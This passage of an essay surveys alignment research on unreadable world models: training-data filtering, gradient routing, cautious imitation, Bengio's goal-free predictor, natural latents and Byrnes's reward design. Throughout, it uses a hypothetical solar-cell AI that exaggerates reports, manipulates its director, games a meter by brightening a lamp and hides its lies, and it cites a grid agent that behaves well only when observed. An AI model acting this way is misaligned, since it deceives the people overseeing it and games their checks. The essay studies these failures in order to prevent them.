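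A system might also manipulate people without having a concept of a person. It could learn that its budget grows after it sends a report with large numbers, and that alone would give it a reason to exaggerate.

Byrnes doubts that designers could keep knowledge of people out of a world model, because an algorithm that can discover cars by looking at a street will also discover people, and one that can figure out an engine can figure out human psychology. Designers could delete people from the training data, but he says this causes other problems, and the idea doesn't require a theory of intelligence. They could search the finished model for its knowledge of people, but then they would have to interpret the model. They could also write a separate module about people by hand and switch it off when necessary, but the rest of the model would still have to learn from unlabelled data and could learn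 about people that way.

### Minds inside the world model

In his other proposal, Mayer would like to constrain the learner so that no world model it builds can contain a dangerous mind, or at least so that this becomes much less likely. A system that predicts a person accurately enough may in effect be running a copy of that person, and the copy might try to escape. Mayer would welcome this if the person were well-meaning, since the copy could think much faster inside a computer and might save the world, but the system might also model a dangerous adversary.

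Byrnes considers this an exotic risk compared with an ordinary planner that has a bad goal. The constraint would not be enough, because the solar-cell system's world model could be free of hidden minds and still correctly predict that the director will believe an exaggerated report.

Ruthenis takes the danger more seriously, because he wants a very powerful world model with no agent attached. In the comments under *Research Agenda*, he suggests finding the "type signature" of an agent, a formal description of what makes something an agent, and then banning anything that fits it from the world model. Nobody has such a description yet. One broad enough to cover every dangerous mind would probably also cover people the model must represent to make accurate predictions, such as the director of the laboratory whose events it is predicting.

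He also suggests training the model on data that contain no agents. He thinks a good simulator of physics and biology would be enough for uploading a mind or enhancing human intelligence, though a simulation used to test an upload would presumably have to contain a mind.

A commenter objected that agents shape nearly all the data we have. People and animals cause much of what happens, and people decide what to measure and record, so even a biology dataset reflects human choices. The commenter thought that removing agents from such data could make the model extremely unreliable, except perhaps in basic physics. This seems right for most tasks anyone would want a general system to do.

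Ruthenis has another answer that does not depend on clean data. A good model would predict agents without simulating them in detail, much as a mathematician can write sin(x) instead of adding up the infinite series x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − …. People predict each other this way, and their mental models of each other don't escape their control. But a rough sketch of a clever opponent may predict that opponent badly, so the model would be safest where its predictions were least precise.

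### Removing knowledge from the training data

Developers already filter language models' training data, and experiments have tested how well this works. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Their strong filter removed every document that contained two or more words from a list of suspicious terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a weaker version, a small classifier checked the suspicious documents in the final stage and kept those it classified as harmless.

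Multiple-choice tests can make such a model look more knowledgeable than it is. On the standard test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general abilities.

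The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by existing methods applied after training. One of those methods, called circuit breaking, scrambles the way a finished model processes harmful text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid that protection but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

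O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not much, and that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing time, since the standard dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to create.

Filtering worked much less well against information that the model receives during use. When questions came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on them. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when the models were trained further and then given the same open-book test. Similarly, a solar-cell system that had never read about people could start learning about the director from the first few emails.

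Filtering may also work better for facts than for skills. If developers removed everything about cyberattacks from a model's training data but kept ordinary programming, the model might still become a capable hacker, because learning to find and fix bugs teaches it a good deal about how to exploit them.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, because a model can be rude or go along with a harmful request without any specific knowledge. Other teams had found that models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, Mayer's proposal is less likely to work, because manipulating people is much more like hacking or rudeness than like a fact about a virus, and a model can learn it from almost any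 story or negotiation.

### Storing knowledge where people can delete it

A filter has to find nearly all the dangerous text, because the model learns from whatever gets through. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting the model read everything while controlling where it stores what it learns. Developers reserve a small part of the network for the dangerous subject, then delete that part after training.

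A later version, by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, is the easiest to follow. Call the reserved weights θ_f and all the others θ_r. When the model reads text labelled as dangerous, it calculates the gradient as usual, but only the reserved weights move:

θ_f ← θ_f − η∇ℓ(θ_f), θ_r ← θ_r.

During training on text labelled as safe, the program sets the weights θ_f to zero so that the other weights learn to work without them. Training on unlabelled text updates all the weights. After training, developers set θ_f to zero permanently.

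The content of the unlabelled dangerous text mostly doesn't spread through the network. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, it helps to predict similar text, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*. In one model, they stored only the word "California" in a reserved place, and related words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" ended up there too.

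Shilov and colleagues measured how much leaks by training a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then trying to remove the Spanish. With a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model read 144 million Spanish tokens without restriction. After the deletion, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the 144 million. The leak shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

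They also trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. The part reserved for biology was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer. To relearn biology, the model needed further training on 92 million tokens of biology text. This was as much as a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment needed, and seven times as much as a model treated with a standard unlearning method after training. The method kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than filtering out all those articles did. It needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance.

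This is one of the best examples of what Mayer hopes for. People change the learning algorithm and get a useful property in the finished network without reading its weights. But the property is a measured tendency, not a guarantee, and it depends on someone labelling at least some of the dangerous text. Shilov and colleagues also expect their models, like models trained on filtered data, to use dangerous information that someone supplies later.

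Deleting part of a network can damage the rest. In a model with 700 million weights, Cloud and colleagues tried to isolate knowledge of viruses by routing what the model learned from just 20 words, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to a reserved part of the network. Deleting that part made the model worse at ordinary text as well as at text about viruses. They repaired it with a little ordinary training and then let it relearn from two documents about viruses. Its loss on text about viruses was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. This is a real difference, but a small one for a method meant to remove a dangerous ability.

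The damage may depend on how the network was trained. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports that routing also makes a network represent the chosen subject more separately from its other knowledge. Isolating knowledge is harder after training. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), researchers tried to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a model that had already learned it. When they restricted the gradients, the rest of the model still scored 68.4% on a test of that knowledge, because restricting gradients controls only where new learning goes.

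Researchers are also trying to prevent a model from learning a forbidden skill after its release. Many networks contain gates whose output barely changes when the input is strongly negative. The gradient there is close to zero, so training hardly moves the weights. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes how to find the gates that matter for learning the skill and push them into this flat region. However, someone with the weights might be able to reset the gates.

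Routing can separate behaviour as well as knowledge. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid to walk to a diamond and not to a ghost. They could observe which one it reached in only some episodes, and the agent could detect which episodes those were. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid the ghost when observed and to go to a nearby ghost when not. With routing, it learned the two behaviours in separate modules, and they used only the diamond module. With 5% of squares under observation, routing worked about as well as other methods did with six times as many.

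This is encouraging for the solar-cell case, where the worry is that the system will be honest only when the director can check. But the two behaviours in the grid never overlap, whereas honestly persuading a director and deceiving one both require knowing what the director believes. Designers could not delete all the knowledge behind the deception without also losing the honest persuasion.

### A learner that asks when its hypotheses disagree

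None of these experiments proves that a system will avoid a particular kind of harm. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves something like this for a system that imitates a person and asks for help when it is unsure. The proof holds whether or not anyone can read the system's hypotheses.

The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the person, each with a prior weight. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the person acts. It then ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose. Like the cautious imitator that Cohen, Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024, it gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model assigns, and lets the person act with the remaining probability θ.

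Suppose four models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, and α is 0.05. The last model would need a weight of 0.05 to stay, so the imitator drops it and keeps the other three. They predict what a scientist would do about a disappointing result:

| | Report it accurately | Ask for more time | Exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
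| Imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |

The imitator's probabilities add up to 0.7, so it asks the scientist 30% of the time. It never exaggerates on its own, because two of the models assign zero probability to exaggerating.

If the correct model is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. The person may also take the action when asked. So if the person would take an action with probability p, its total probability is at most

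p + θp = (1 + θ)p.

At worst this doubles the probability at each step, so over ten steps no outcome can become more than 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times likelier than if the person had acted throughout. For long runs, the guarantee is useful only if θ shrinks. The main theorem limits how much asking there can be:

expected value of Σθ³ ≤ (|A|/α³)(24/w + 12),

where the sum covers all steps, |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the prior weight of the correct model. Since the total is finite, the imitator must ask less and less often in the long run. The correct model also stays among those kept at every step with a probability of at least 1 − α/w.

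The guaranteed limits are very weak. With ten possible actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, there is up to a 10% chance of losing the correct model at some point, and the sum can reach about 24 trillion, so the theorem allows the imitator to ask at every one of its first 24 trillion steps. Making α ten times smaller lowers that chance to 1% but raises the 24 trillion limit a thousandfold. Cohen and colleagues also prove that very unlikely disasters stay unlikely over long runs, but that bound falls so slowly that, with numbers like these, it is useless for any realistic disaster.

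The imitator does far better in a small simulation than the theorem guarantees. It works for a travel agency with three clients and has to learn what sort of restaurant each one likes from about half a million possible models. Clients leave if the recommendations clearly don't match their taste. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which involved a request, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. If all the models start out equally likely, the theorem's limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ questions. So the method may need far fewer questions in practice than the proof suggests, at least where the person follows a simple pattern.

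The proof assumes that the correct model of the person is on the list, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. Designers also have to choose α without knowing w. The proof also requires the world to respond the same way to the imitator as to the person, which might not happen if the director trusts a machine's figures more than a scientist's. Even a perfect imitator would sometimes exaggerate if the scientist does, and it would be no better than the scientist at designing solar cells.

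### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system, called Scientist AI, that could go beyond human knowledge without acting at all. It would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities. Its world model would be allowed to include people and dangerous agents. The system should understand them well enough to predict what they will do, but have no goals of its own.

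One part of the system proposes theories T that might explain the data D. Another part answers a question x by averaging over the theories:

P(y | x, D) = Σ_T P(T | D) P(y | x, T),

where y is a possible answer. Bengio and colleagues expect the theories to be largely readable, since a short theory made of simple causes gets a higher weight. The part that answers questions would be a neural network and would often be unreadable, much as a physicist can predict how water will splash without being able to explain the prediction.

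They give several reasons why such a system should not develop goals. It learns from a fixed set of data, and the effects of its answers on the world don't influence its training. It keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot carry out a plan over time. People can also ask it to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Otherwise, a published prediction of who will win an election, for example, could change the result, and a system that could choose among several self-fulfilling answers would have some power over events.

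The system might still learn a theory that predicts well until some opportunity arises and then gives answers designed to influence people. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a theory needs extra instructions, and each extra bit halves its prior weight. With ten extra bits, it starts with 1/1,024 of the weight of the same theory without them. They add that planning how to influence people uses computation that the network needs for accurate predictions.

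The first argument is less reassuring than it looks. As with a learned imitator, data from before the opportunity fit both theories equally well, so the hidden-agenda theory would keep its weight of 1/1,024 no matter how long the system trained. There might also be many such theories, and their weights would add up.

Averaging makes a dishonest theory with about 1/1,025 of the total weight fairly harmless. Suppose the honest theory puts the risk of a proposed action at 5% and the dishonest one puts it at zero. The average is 4.995%, so the dishonest theory barely hides the risk. False alarms could have a larger effect. If the honest theory puts the risk at zero and the dishonest one at 100%, the average is about 0.1%, which is enough to block a safe action if people accept only risks below one in a million. A system that picked one theory at random, by weight, for each answer would be less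 safe, because about one in every 1,025 answers would come from the dishonest theory alone.

This assumes that the network calculates the average correctly, but Bengio and colleagues say it will only approximate it. They compare the search for good theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, since nobody can be sure of having found them all. They suggest starting from existing scientific theories and having the system estimate its own errors, so that people can allow a margin for safety. They also expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, which would make the system safer as it became more capable, unlike agents that become more dangerous.

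*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the case further, arguing separately that the predictions would be accurate and that using them would be safe. Both arguments are only partly formal and depend on the predictor coming close to the correct Bayesian answer. "Honest" here means that the predictor's answers depend on its data and assumptions and never on the answers' possible effects. This definition is clearer than most, but developers would still have to show that a trained network meets it.

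A system without goals also needs a way to decide what to investigate. Bengio and colleagues would have it propose experiments based on how much they are expected to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right, and people would carry them out. This partly answers the objection to Ruthenis that only an agent has a reason to study one thing rather than another. But experiments on trivial subjects, such as how shirts wrinkle, also reduce uncertainty, so people would still have to choose the subject.

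Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to help scientists with their research and also serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. The predictor would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm under any plausible reading of the safety rules, and block the action if the chance is too high. In the solar-cell case, it could warn the laboratory that the planner's report will mislead the director. Bengio and colleagues think more research is needed to find out whether the guardrail would hold against a powerful agent that hides its aims.

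People could also turn the predictor itself into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to reach a goal and telling it what happened. Bengio and colleagues rely on further guardrails, security and laws to prevent this. If someone connected the predictor to a planner whose only goal is electricity, the predictor would truthfully predict that an exaggerated report will bring in more money, and the planner would send the report.

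## Can a readable goal be attached to an unreadable world model?

The obvious remedy for a planner that pursues only electricity is a better goal. In the discussion of Byrnes's 2025 question about inscrutable numbers, one commenter thought that most people would accept an unreadable world model if they were confident that the system had the right values. A superintelligent system will know many things that people don't, so nobody can expect to understand everything it knows, but its values could be as simple as people chose to make them.

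The commenter was thinking of AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. Like Cohen and colleagues' ideal imitator, AIXI weighs every program that fits its observations and favours short ones. It then takes the action that leads to the most reward on average. Nobody can run AIXI, but it keeps prediction separate from values. The commenter hoped that researchers could find the same separation inside a trained network, leave the predicting part alone, and replace the part that supplies the reward.

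An agent of this kind chooses the action a with the highest

Σ_w P_M(w | a) U(w),

where w is a possible course of events, P_M(w | a) is the probability that the world model M gives it if the agent takes action a, and U(w) is a score for how good it is. People can leave P_M unreadable. But somebody has to write U, and U has to mention something in w.

In AIXI, U depends only on the agent's inputs. At each step the agent receives a reward r along with its other observations, and U(w) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m. Every program AIXI considers has to output these rewards, so AIXI can add them up without anyone knowing what the rest of the program represents.

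In the solar-cell case, the number could come from a meter. Suppose the laboratory's software calculates efficiency using a fixed lamp intensity of 1,000 watts per square metre, and the present cell converts 20% of the light. If the system turns the lamp up to 1,500 watts per square metre without correcting the software, the meter will show 30%. Years of research might produce a cell that converts 28%, so a planner that maximises the reading will turn up the lamp instead.

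The designers could instead write U in terms of the cell's true efficiency. A good world model probably contains it, because predicting the meter reading requires distinguishing the cell from the lamp. But the two may be labeled only ENTITY 41207 and ENTITY 88316 in the model, and if the designers pick the wrong one, the system will pursue bright lamps instead of efficient cells.

### Values about things nobody observes

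Wentworth described this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) and called it the main conceptual barrier to alignment. He took the name from earlier posts by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. People mostly value things they infer, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. In a statistical model, the inferred things are *latent variables*, which nobody observes directly. Wentworth thinks the hard part is saying what these variables refer to, in the world or in another mind's model of it, and that the values themselves are easier.

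His opening example is an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world a genocide is taking place, but none of the pictures show it, so the person ranks that world normally even though they would hate it. If a few pictures did show mass graves, usually in news reports, the AI might learn that people want such things kept out of the news. A solar-cell system that learned from the director's rankings of project summaries could similarly conclude that the director dislikes only visible fraud.

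Asking people to rank actions instead of outcomes doesn't solve this. They can't work out everything an action will lead to, and their picture of the world may be wrong. Some actions may not fit that picture at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted a medieval scholar's. Watching what people do wouldn't be enough either, because they also care about things their choices never affect. For example, someone can hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago is living happily, even if they never find out.

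Wentworth ends with a dilemma about whose world model the AI should use to plan. If it uses the human's, it will predict badly wherever the human is mistaken, but the things the human values may have no counterpart in the AI's own model. For example, a person may sincerely want ghosts to be happy, but nothing in an accurate world model corresponds to ghosts.

Many concepts, unlike ghosts, correspond to patterns in the world. Wentworth points out that even an alien could notice that trees are a repeating pattern, because examining one tree is a good way to learn about others. His later work tries to turn this observation into a theorem.

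### When one mind can compute another's concept

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Alice explains these predictions with a concept A and Bob with a concept B, and the two concepts may be completely different. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that A is a function of B, whatever concept Bob uses.

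The answer involves two conditions. *Mediation* means that the concept accounts for everything that connects the two parts, so that for someone who knows A, learning X₁ reveals nothing more about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) P(X₂ | A).

*Redundancy* means that either part alone is enough to work out the concept:

A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A concept that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if A is a natural latent and B satisfies mediation, then B determines A.

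The exact case has a short proof. Fix any value of B, and let p be the probability that f₁(X₁) equals some particular value v. Since f₂(X₂) always agrees with f₁(X₁), the probability that both equal v is also p. But the two parts are independent given B, so this probability is also p × p. Hence p = p², which is true only if p is 0 or 1. This holds for every v, so B determines the value of A.

The redundancy condition cannot be weakened. Bob could use X₁ itself as his concept, because X₁ trivially accounts for its own connection with X₂. If Alice's concept must be computable even from that choice, then X₁ alone must determine it. By the same argument, X₂ alone must also determine it, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

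A coin makes this more concrete. Somebody flips a coin of unknown bias b 1,000 times. Let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the last 500. For someone who knows b, the first half says nothing more about the second, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The share of heads in 500 flips typically misses b by about

√(b(1 − b)/500) ≤ √(0.25/500) ≈ 0.022,

so either half gives the bias to within about 0.02. If the first half has 352 heads and the second has 345, the estimates are 0.704 and 0.690. They don't match exactly, but both round to 0.7, and the bias rounded to the nearest tenth is close to a natural latent. The exception is a coin near a boundary such as 0.65, where one half may round up and the other down.

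Suppose Alice thinks about the coin's bias b, while Bob, who has no concept of bias, tracks the odds o = b/(1 − b). If his odds are 7 to 3, Alice's bias is b = o/(1 + o) = 0.7. Bob could also have stored something much stranger, such as a description of how the metal is distributed. As long as it explains everything the two halves have in common, some formula turns it into Alice's rounded bias, except in those boundary cases.

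### How the errors grow

Real concepts will meet the conditions only roughly, so the theorem also has an approximate version. It measures error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin before it lands. If mediation fails by at most ε_med and redundancy by at most ε_red, then someone who knows B is left with an uncertainty about A of at most

ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a case with two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin, where every bias is equally likely. The concept is whether the first batch had more heads or more tails. Someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this on average, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem therefore guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it on average.

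An error of 0.12 bits is small for one concept between two large batches of observations. The proven bound gets worse as the number of parts increases, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations into a few big chunks. Errors can also add up across concepts. If a plan depended on 50 concepts, each with 0.12 bits of uncertainty, the total could reach 6 bits, as much as not knowing which of 64 equally likely possibilities is true.

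For a planner, the more serious weakness is that these figures are averages over the situations the model expects. A translation of a yes-or-no concept that is right 99.9% of the time has an error of only about 0.01 bits. But a planner that searches for the highest score could end up in the remaining 0.1%, because a wrong translation may be what makes a plan score well.

### Which human concepts qualify

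Temperature is a good example of a natural latent. Measuring any sizeable piece of a gas at equilibrium gives almost the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one piece provide almost no further information about those in a distant piece. A solar cell's efficiency should also qualify if two laboratories test the cell with separate lamps.

The efficiency stops qualifying as the natural latent if both laboratories share a lamp that is brighter than their software assumes. The natural latent is then the efficiency multiplied by the lamp's error, because that product is what the two sets of readings have in common. The mathematics is still correct, but the designers get the quantity they were trying to avoid. They have to choose the observations well, which requires knowing how someone might tamper with them.

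Deception is a much worse candidate for a natural latent. To deceive the director is, roughly, to send a report (X₁) that doesn't match the laboratory's records (X₂). Nobody can detect the mismatch from either one alone, so redundancy fails. The director's later decisions don't help much, because a director who believes a false report behaves like one who has read a true report of the same results. A lie that people discover leaves traces in many places, such as emails, meetings and budgets. "Discovered deception" is therefore closer to a natural latent than "deception" is, and an AI that learned to avoid the more natural concept would learn to hide its lies.

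The conditions also require people and the AI to make roughly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. That is reasonable for coins and lamps, but it becomes less reasonable as the AI gets better than people at predicting something, and Mayer's project needs an AI that can do what people can't.

Even with a perfect natural latent, the theorem guarantees only that some function turns the AI's concepts into the human one, and we would still have to find that function. If the AI's model had only ten yes-or-no entries, there would be 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, different ways to compute a yes-or-no concept from them. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents, and that this is hard.

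Babies can attach a new word to the right concept after a handful of examples. Wentworth and Lorell take this as evidence that babies do nearly all the work of narrowing down possible meanings before they hear the word. If an AI's concepts are similar enough to ours, a few labelled examples might also be enough to locate one. This is a reason for optimism about concepts like trees and temperatures, but parents can see when a baby points at the wrong thing, and we may not be able to see the same mistake in an AI whose world model we can't read.

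### Changing the target of a search

Wentworth has proposed that if researchers found the right concept, they could use it to redirect a trained network. He assumes that capable networks develop a general search procedure, which takes a description of a goal and looks for ways to reach it. Researchers would locate where the network stores the search's goal and replace it with the concept they want.

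A hand-written planner has a place to attach a goal by design. In a trained network, researchers would have to find both the search and the concept the goal refers to, and finding the search may not be enough. In the chess network Leela, the look-ahead often identified the right move, only for later layers to replace it with a safer one. Giving the search a new target would not have changed what those layers did.

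*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* suggests a readable world model would make the job easier, because researchers could leave the search alone and train the AI towards the target they had found. One target it considers is human values, though people may be too inconsistent for the phrase to refer to anything definite. Another is the process by which people work out their values, which the AI could help to complete. A third is "do what I mean". Anyone who knew how to translate between human concepts and the AI's could program the AI to translate its instructions correctly.

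The essay also expresses hope that the whole world model can be decoded at once. It argues that all concepts should share a format, since the planner and the other parts of the system must be able to use any of them. Early evidence from language models was mixed. When researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, what it said about the tower reflected the change, but it didn't mention the tower when the subject was Rome. Changing a fact about cheese didn't change what the model said about particular cheeses. The essay suggests that more capable systems will have a more unified world model. If they don't, marking "deception" in one place could leave other versions of the concept unmarked.

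### Marking a learned concept as good

Byrnes (2023) describes a simpler version of the same idea in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*. It is for an AI that nobody has built yet, whose learning algorithm resembles the human brain's. He expects such an AI to learn a world model and a value for each thought it can have about the world.

He starts with a person who hears someone they hugely admire say that the moon is the best thing there is. The person becomes a moon enthusiast, who collects moon-themed cards and would be horrified by a plan to blow up the moon. Byrnes thinks that the brain has attached a high value to the concept "moon", and that every thought containing the concept now gets a share of it. In his simplified model, the value of a thought is a weighted average over the concepts that make it up:

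value of thought = Σ wᵢvᵢ,

where vᵢ is the value of concept i and wᵢ is how much the thought is about it.

Developers could do the same on purpose. They would let the AI learn about the world until it has a concept of human flourishing, find the activity that corresponds to the concept, and give it a very high value. To find it, they might play the AI videos and record what is active when somebody says the words "human flourishing". They could leave the rest of the world model unread. Byrnes expects the ability to attach a value to a concept to be part of the source code, so the method would still use knowledge of the algorithm. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he mentions the desire to invent a better solar cell as another that developers might install this way.

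Under the weighted average, such an AI could still go wrong. Suppose "better cell" has a value of 10, "honest report" has a value of 6, and everything else has a value of zero. The thought of reporting honestly and getting a small grant might be 40% about the cell, 40% about honesty and 20% about paperwork, which gives 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.4. The thought of exaggerating and getting a large grant might be 70% about the cell and 30% about the exaggeration, which gives 7, so the AI exaggerates even though it values honesty. This choice depends on how the AI happens to think about the plan. If the second thought had been 50% about the exaggeration, it would have scored only 5, and the AI would have reported honestly.

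Byrnes raises most of the objections himself. The activity recorded during the videos might represent a person *saying* "human flourishing", so developers would have to study the candidate concept before using it. The AI might object to people changing themselves with technology, because they would no longer resemble the humans it learned about. Setting all other values to zero might leave it unable to keep its batteries charged, but if it can acquire new values for useful habits, some of those could compete with the original goal. The method doesn't work for "I am being sincerely helpful", because nobody can tell from the AI's behaviour whether the recorded activity corresponds to sincere help or pretence.

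He is more confident that the AI would not fool itself. A moon enthusiast would not decide to believe that a paper circle on the ceiling is the moon, because that plan is terrible by their present values. A commenter on *Plan for mediocre alignment* replied that people do this all the time. Some bodybuilders inject oil to make their muscles look bigger, and people who say they value harmony often avoid arguments, which leaves the conflict unresolved. The commenter added that once someone values the paper moon, they will keep the mistake because it fits their present values. This is a serious problem for a plan that depends on choosing the right concept once.

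### Advice and manipulation

A developer who wanted the AI to advise people without manipulating them would also have to find the concepts of advice and manipulation in the world model. Byrnes told Mayer that the model's format would not separate the two. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he also doubts that they have a precise definition.

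He thinks that people understand manipulation through an intuitive picture of free will, in which a person's wants have no earlier causes. If Bob lies about what a button does and somebody presses it, the press seems to come from Bob's will. But wants do have causes, such as hormones, upbringing and what other people have said. The better someone can predict a person, the less sense it makes to ask whether that person's decision came from them or from outside. An AI that predicts people very well may therefore conclude that "manipulation" doesn't refer to anything real.

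Byrnes considers several replacements. One is to penalise the AI for any difference between what a person wants after talking to it and what they would have wanted if it had done nothing. The proposal's author offered this only as a stopgap, and it discourages the AI even from telling people true facts, since facts can change what they want. Another is to compare the person's conclusions with the ones they would reach after unlimited time to reflect. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering but doesn't know how to give an AI such an abstract motive.

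The proposal Byrnes likes best requires the AI not to care what the person ends up wanting. That would stop the solar-cell system from steering the director towards a larger budget, but it would also make the AI a poor teacher. Byrnes argues that to explain something new and surprising, the AI has to notice where its listener is confused and try to clear up the confusion, so it has to care what the listener believes. Beliefs and wants are too closely linked for it to care about one and ignore the other.

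He calls his conclusion a guess, and a list of failed definitions doesn't prove that no good one exists. People also agree about many cases. For example, anyone at the laboratory could object to a false efficiency figure without a theory of free will. Vague concepts cause more trouble when an AI searches hard for plans that are borderline cases.

### Concepts in new situations

A concept that works today may also become ambiguous later. Suppose the developers have given a high value to "telling the director the truth", and the solar-cell system learned what this means from ordinary emails. A year later, the director reads only summaries written by another AI. The solar-cell system could send a report in which every sentence is true, worded so that the summary will be misleading. In the old examples, writing true sentences and leaving the director well informed always went together, so those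 examples don't determine whether this report counts as telling the director the truth. The system has to settle somehow which of the two it values.

Byrnes's 2023 plan gives developers no control over how this is settled, and he says they would just have to hope for the best. At the end of 2025, the clash with continued learning was still among his main worries about the plan. One reply to his work on this subject was that an AI might handle an unfamiliar case as people do, by thinking about it for longer and consulting its feelings again. Claude Opus arguably does this already. It would help if the AI's feelings were sound to begin with.

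In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes a related dilemma about whether to fix some of an AI's values permanently. If developers leave a value such as "torture is bad" open to change, they can't predict what the AI will want after it has learned far more and technology has changed. Fixing the value rules out moral progress and produces a system that may break when its concepts shift.

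### Designing the reward function

Byrnes has put much of his own effort into a different part of the system, the *reward function*. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from this function, which developers write to score what has just happened. The agent's learned values gradually come to predict the score. The reward function is short, readable code, and in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) Byrnes argues that it has an enormous effect on what the agent becomes. AlphaZero becomes superb at winning if it gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and superb at losing if the signs are swapped. Yet a 300-page reinforcement learning textbook may spend only a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be.

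Writing a reward function doesn't avoid the pointers problem. Byrnes argues that a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, because the code can respond only to lies that something detects. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he adds that learning tends to make an agent's motives fit the reward function too well, so the agent exploits the function's errors and odd cases. If the laboratory rewarded its system for the director's praise, the system could learn to force the director to praise it.

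According to a comment on *Reward Function Design*, another of his 2025 posts, anyone who could write the desired motive perfectly in code wouldn't need a reward function, because they could put the motive straight into the planner. Rewards are for motives that nobody can write down, and Byrnes thinks evolution faced the same difficulty. Genes can't specify which brain cells will represent a friend, since each brain has to learn this. Some people still grow up compassionate and honest. *Reward Function Design* treats human social instincts as evidence that a suitable reward function can exist.

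This makes the brain an example of what the commenter who proposed AIXI hoped for. Byrnes divides it into a part that learns, mainly the cortex, and a part that steers, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supplies the rewards. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses this division and predicts that some of the most relevant insights about alignment will come from studying how the steering part teaches the learner. Here Byrnes agrees with Mayer that knowing how intelligence works would help. Byrnes wants to know how rewards turn into motives, not how to make the learner more capable.

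*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* contains Byrnes's most detailed attempt to use it. *Sympathy Reward* makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy. Byrnes expects that this reward alone would produce a ruthless AI that might keep everyone permanently drugged. *Approval Reward* makes it pleasant to think that someone you admire thinks well of you. In people, it grows into pride in being honest or helpful, even when nobody is watching. Byrnes hopes that pride would restrain the AI's ruthlessness.

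An AI that wants the director's approval can learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because how it comes across affects what the director does next. Byrnes therefore prefers to start from a desire unrelated to other people. He thinks his own scrupulous honesty grew out of a dislike of feeling confused, and that an AI that enjoyed clearing up its own confusion might come to take pride in clearing up other people's. He admits that this is a convoluted way to make an AI honest, and although it is currently his favourite plan, he expects it to fail.

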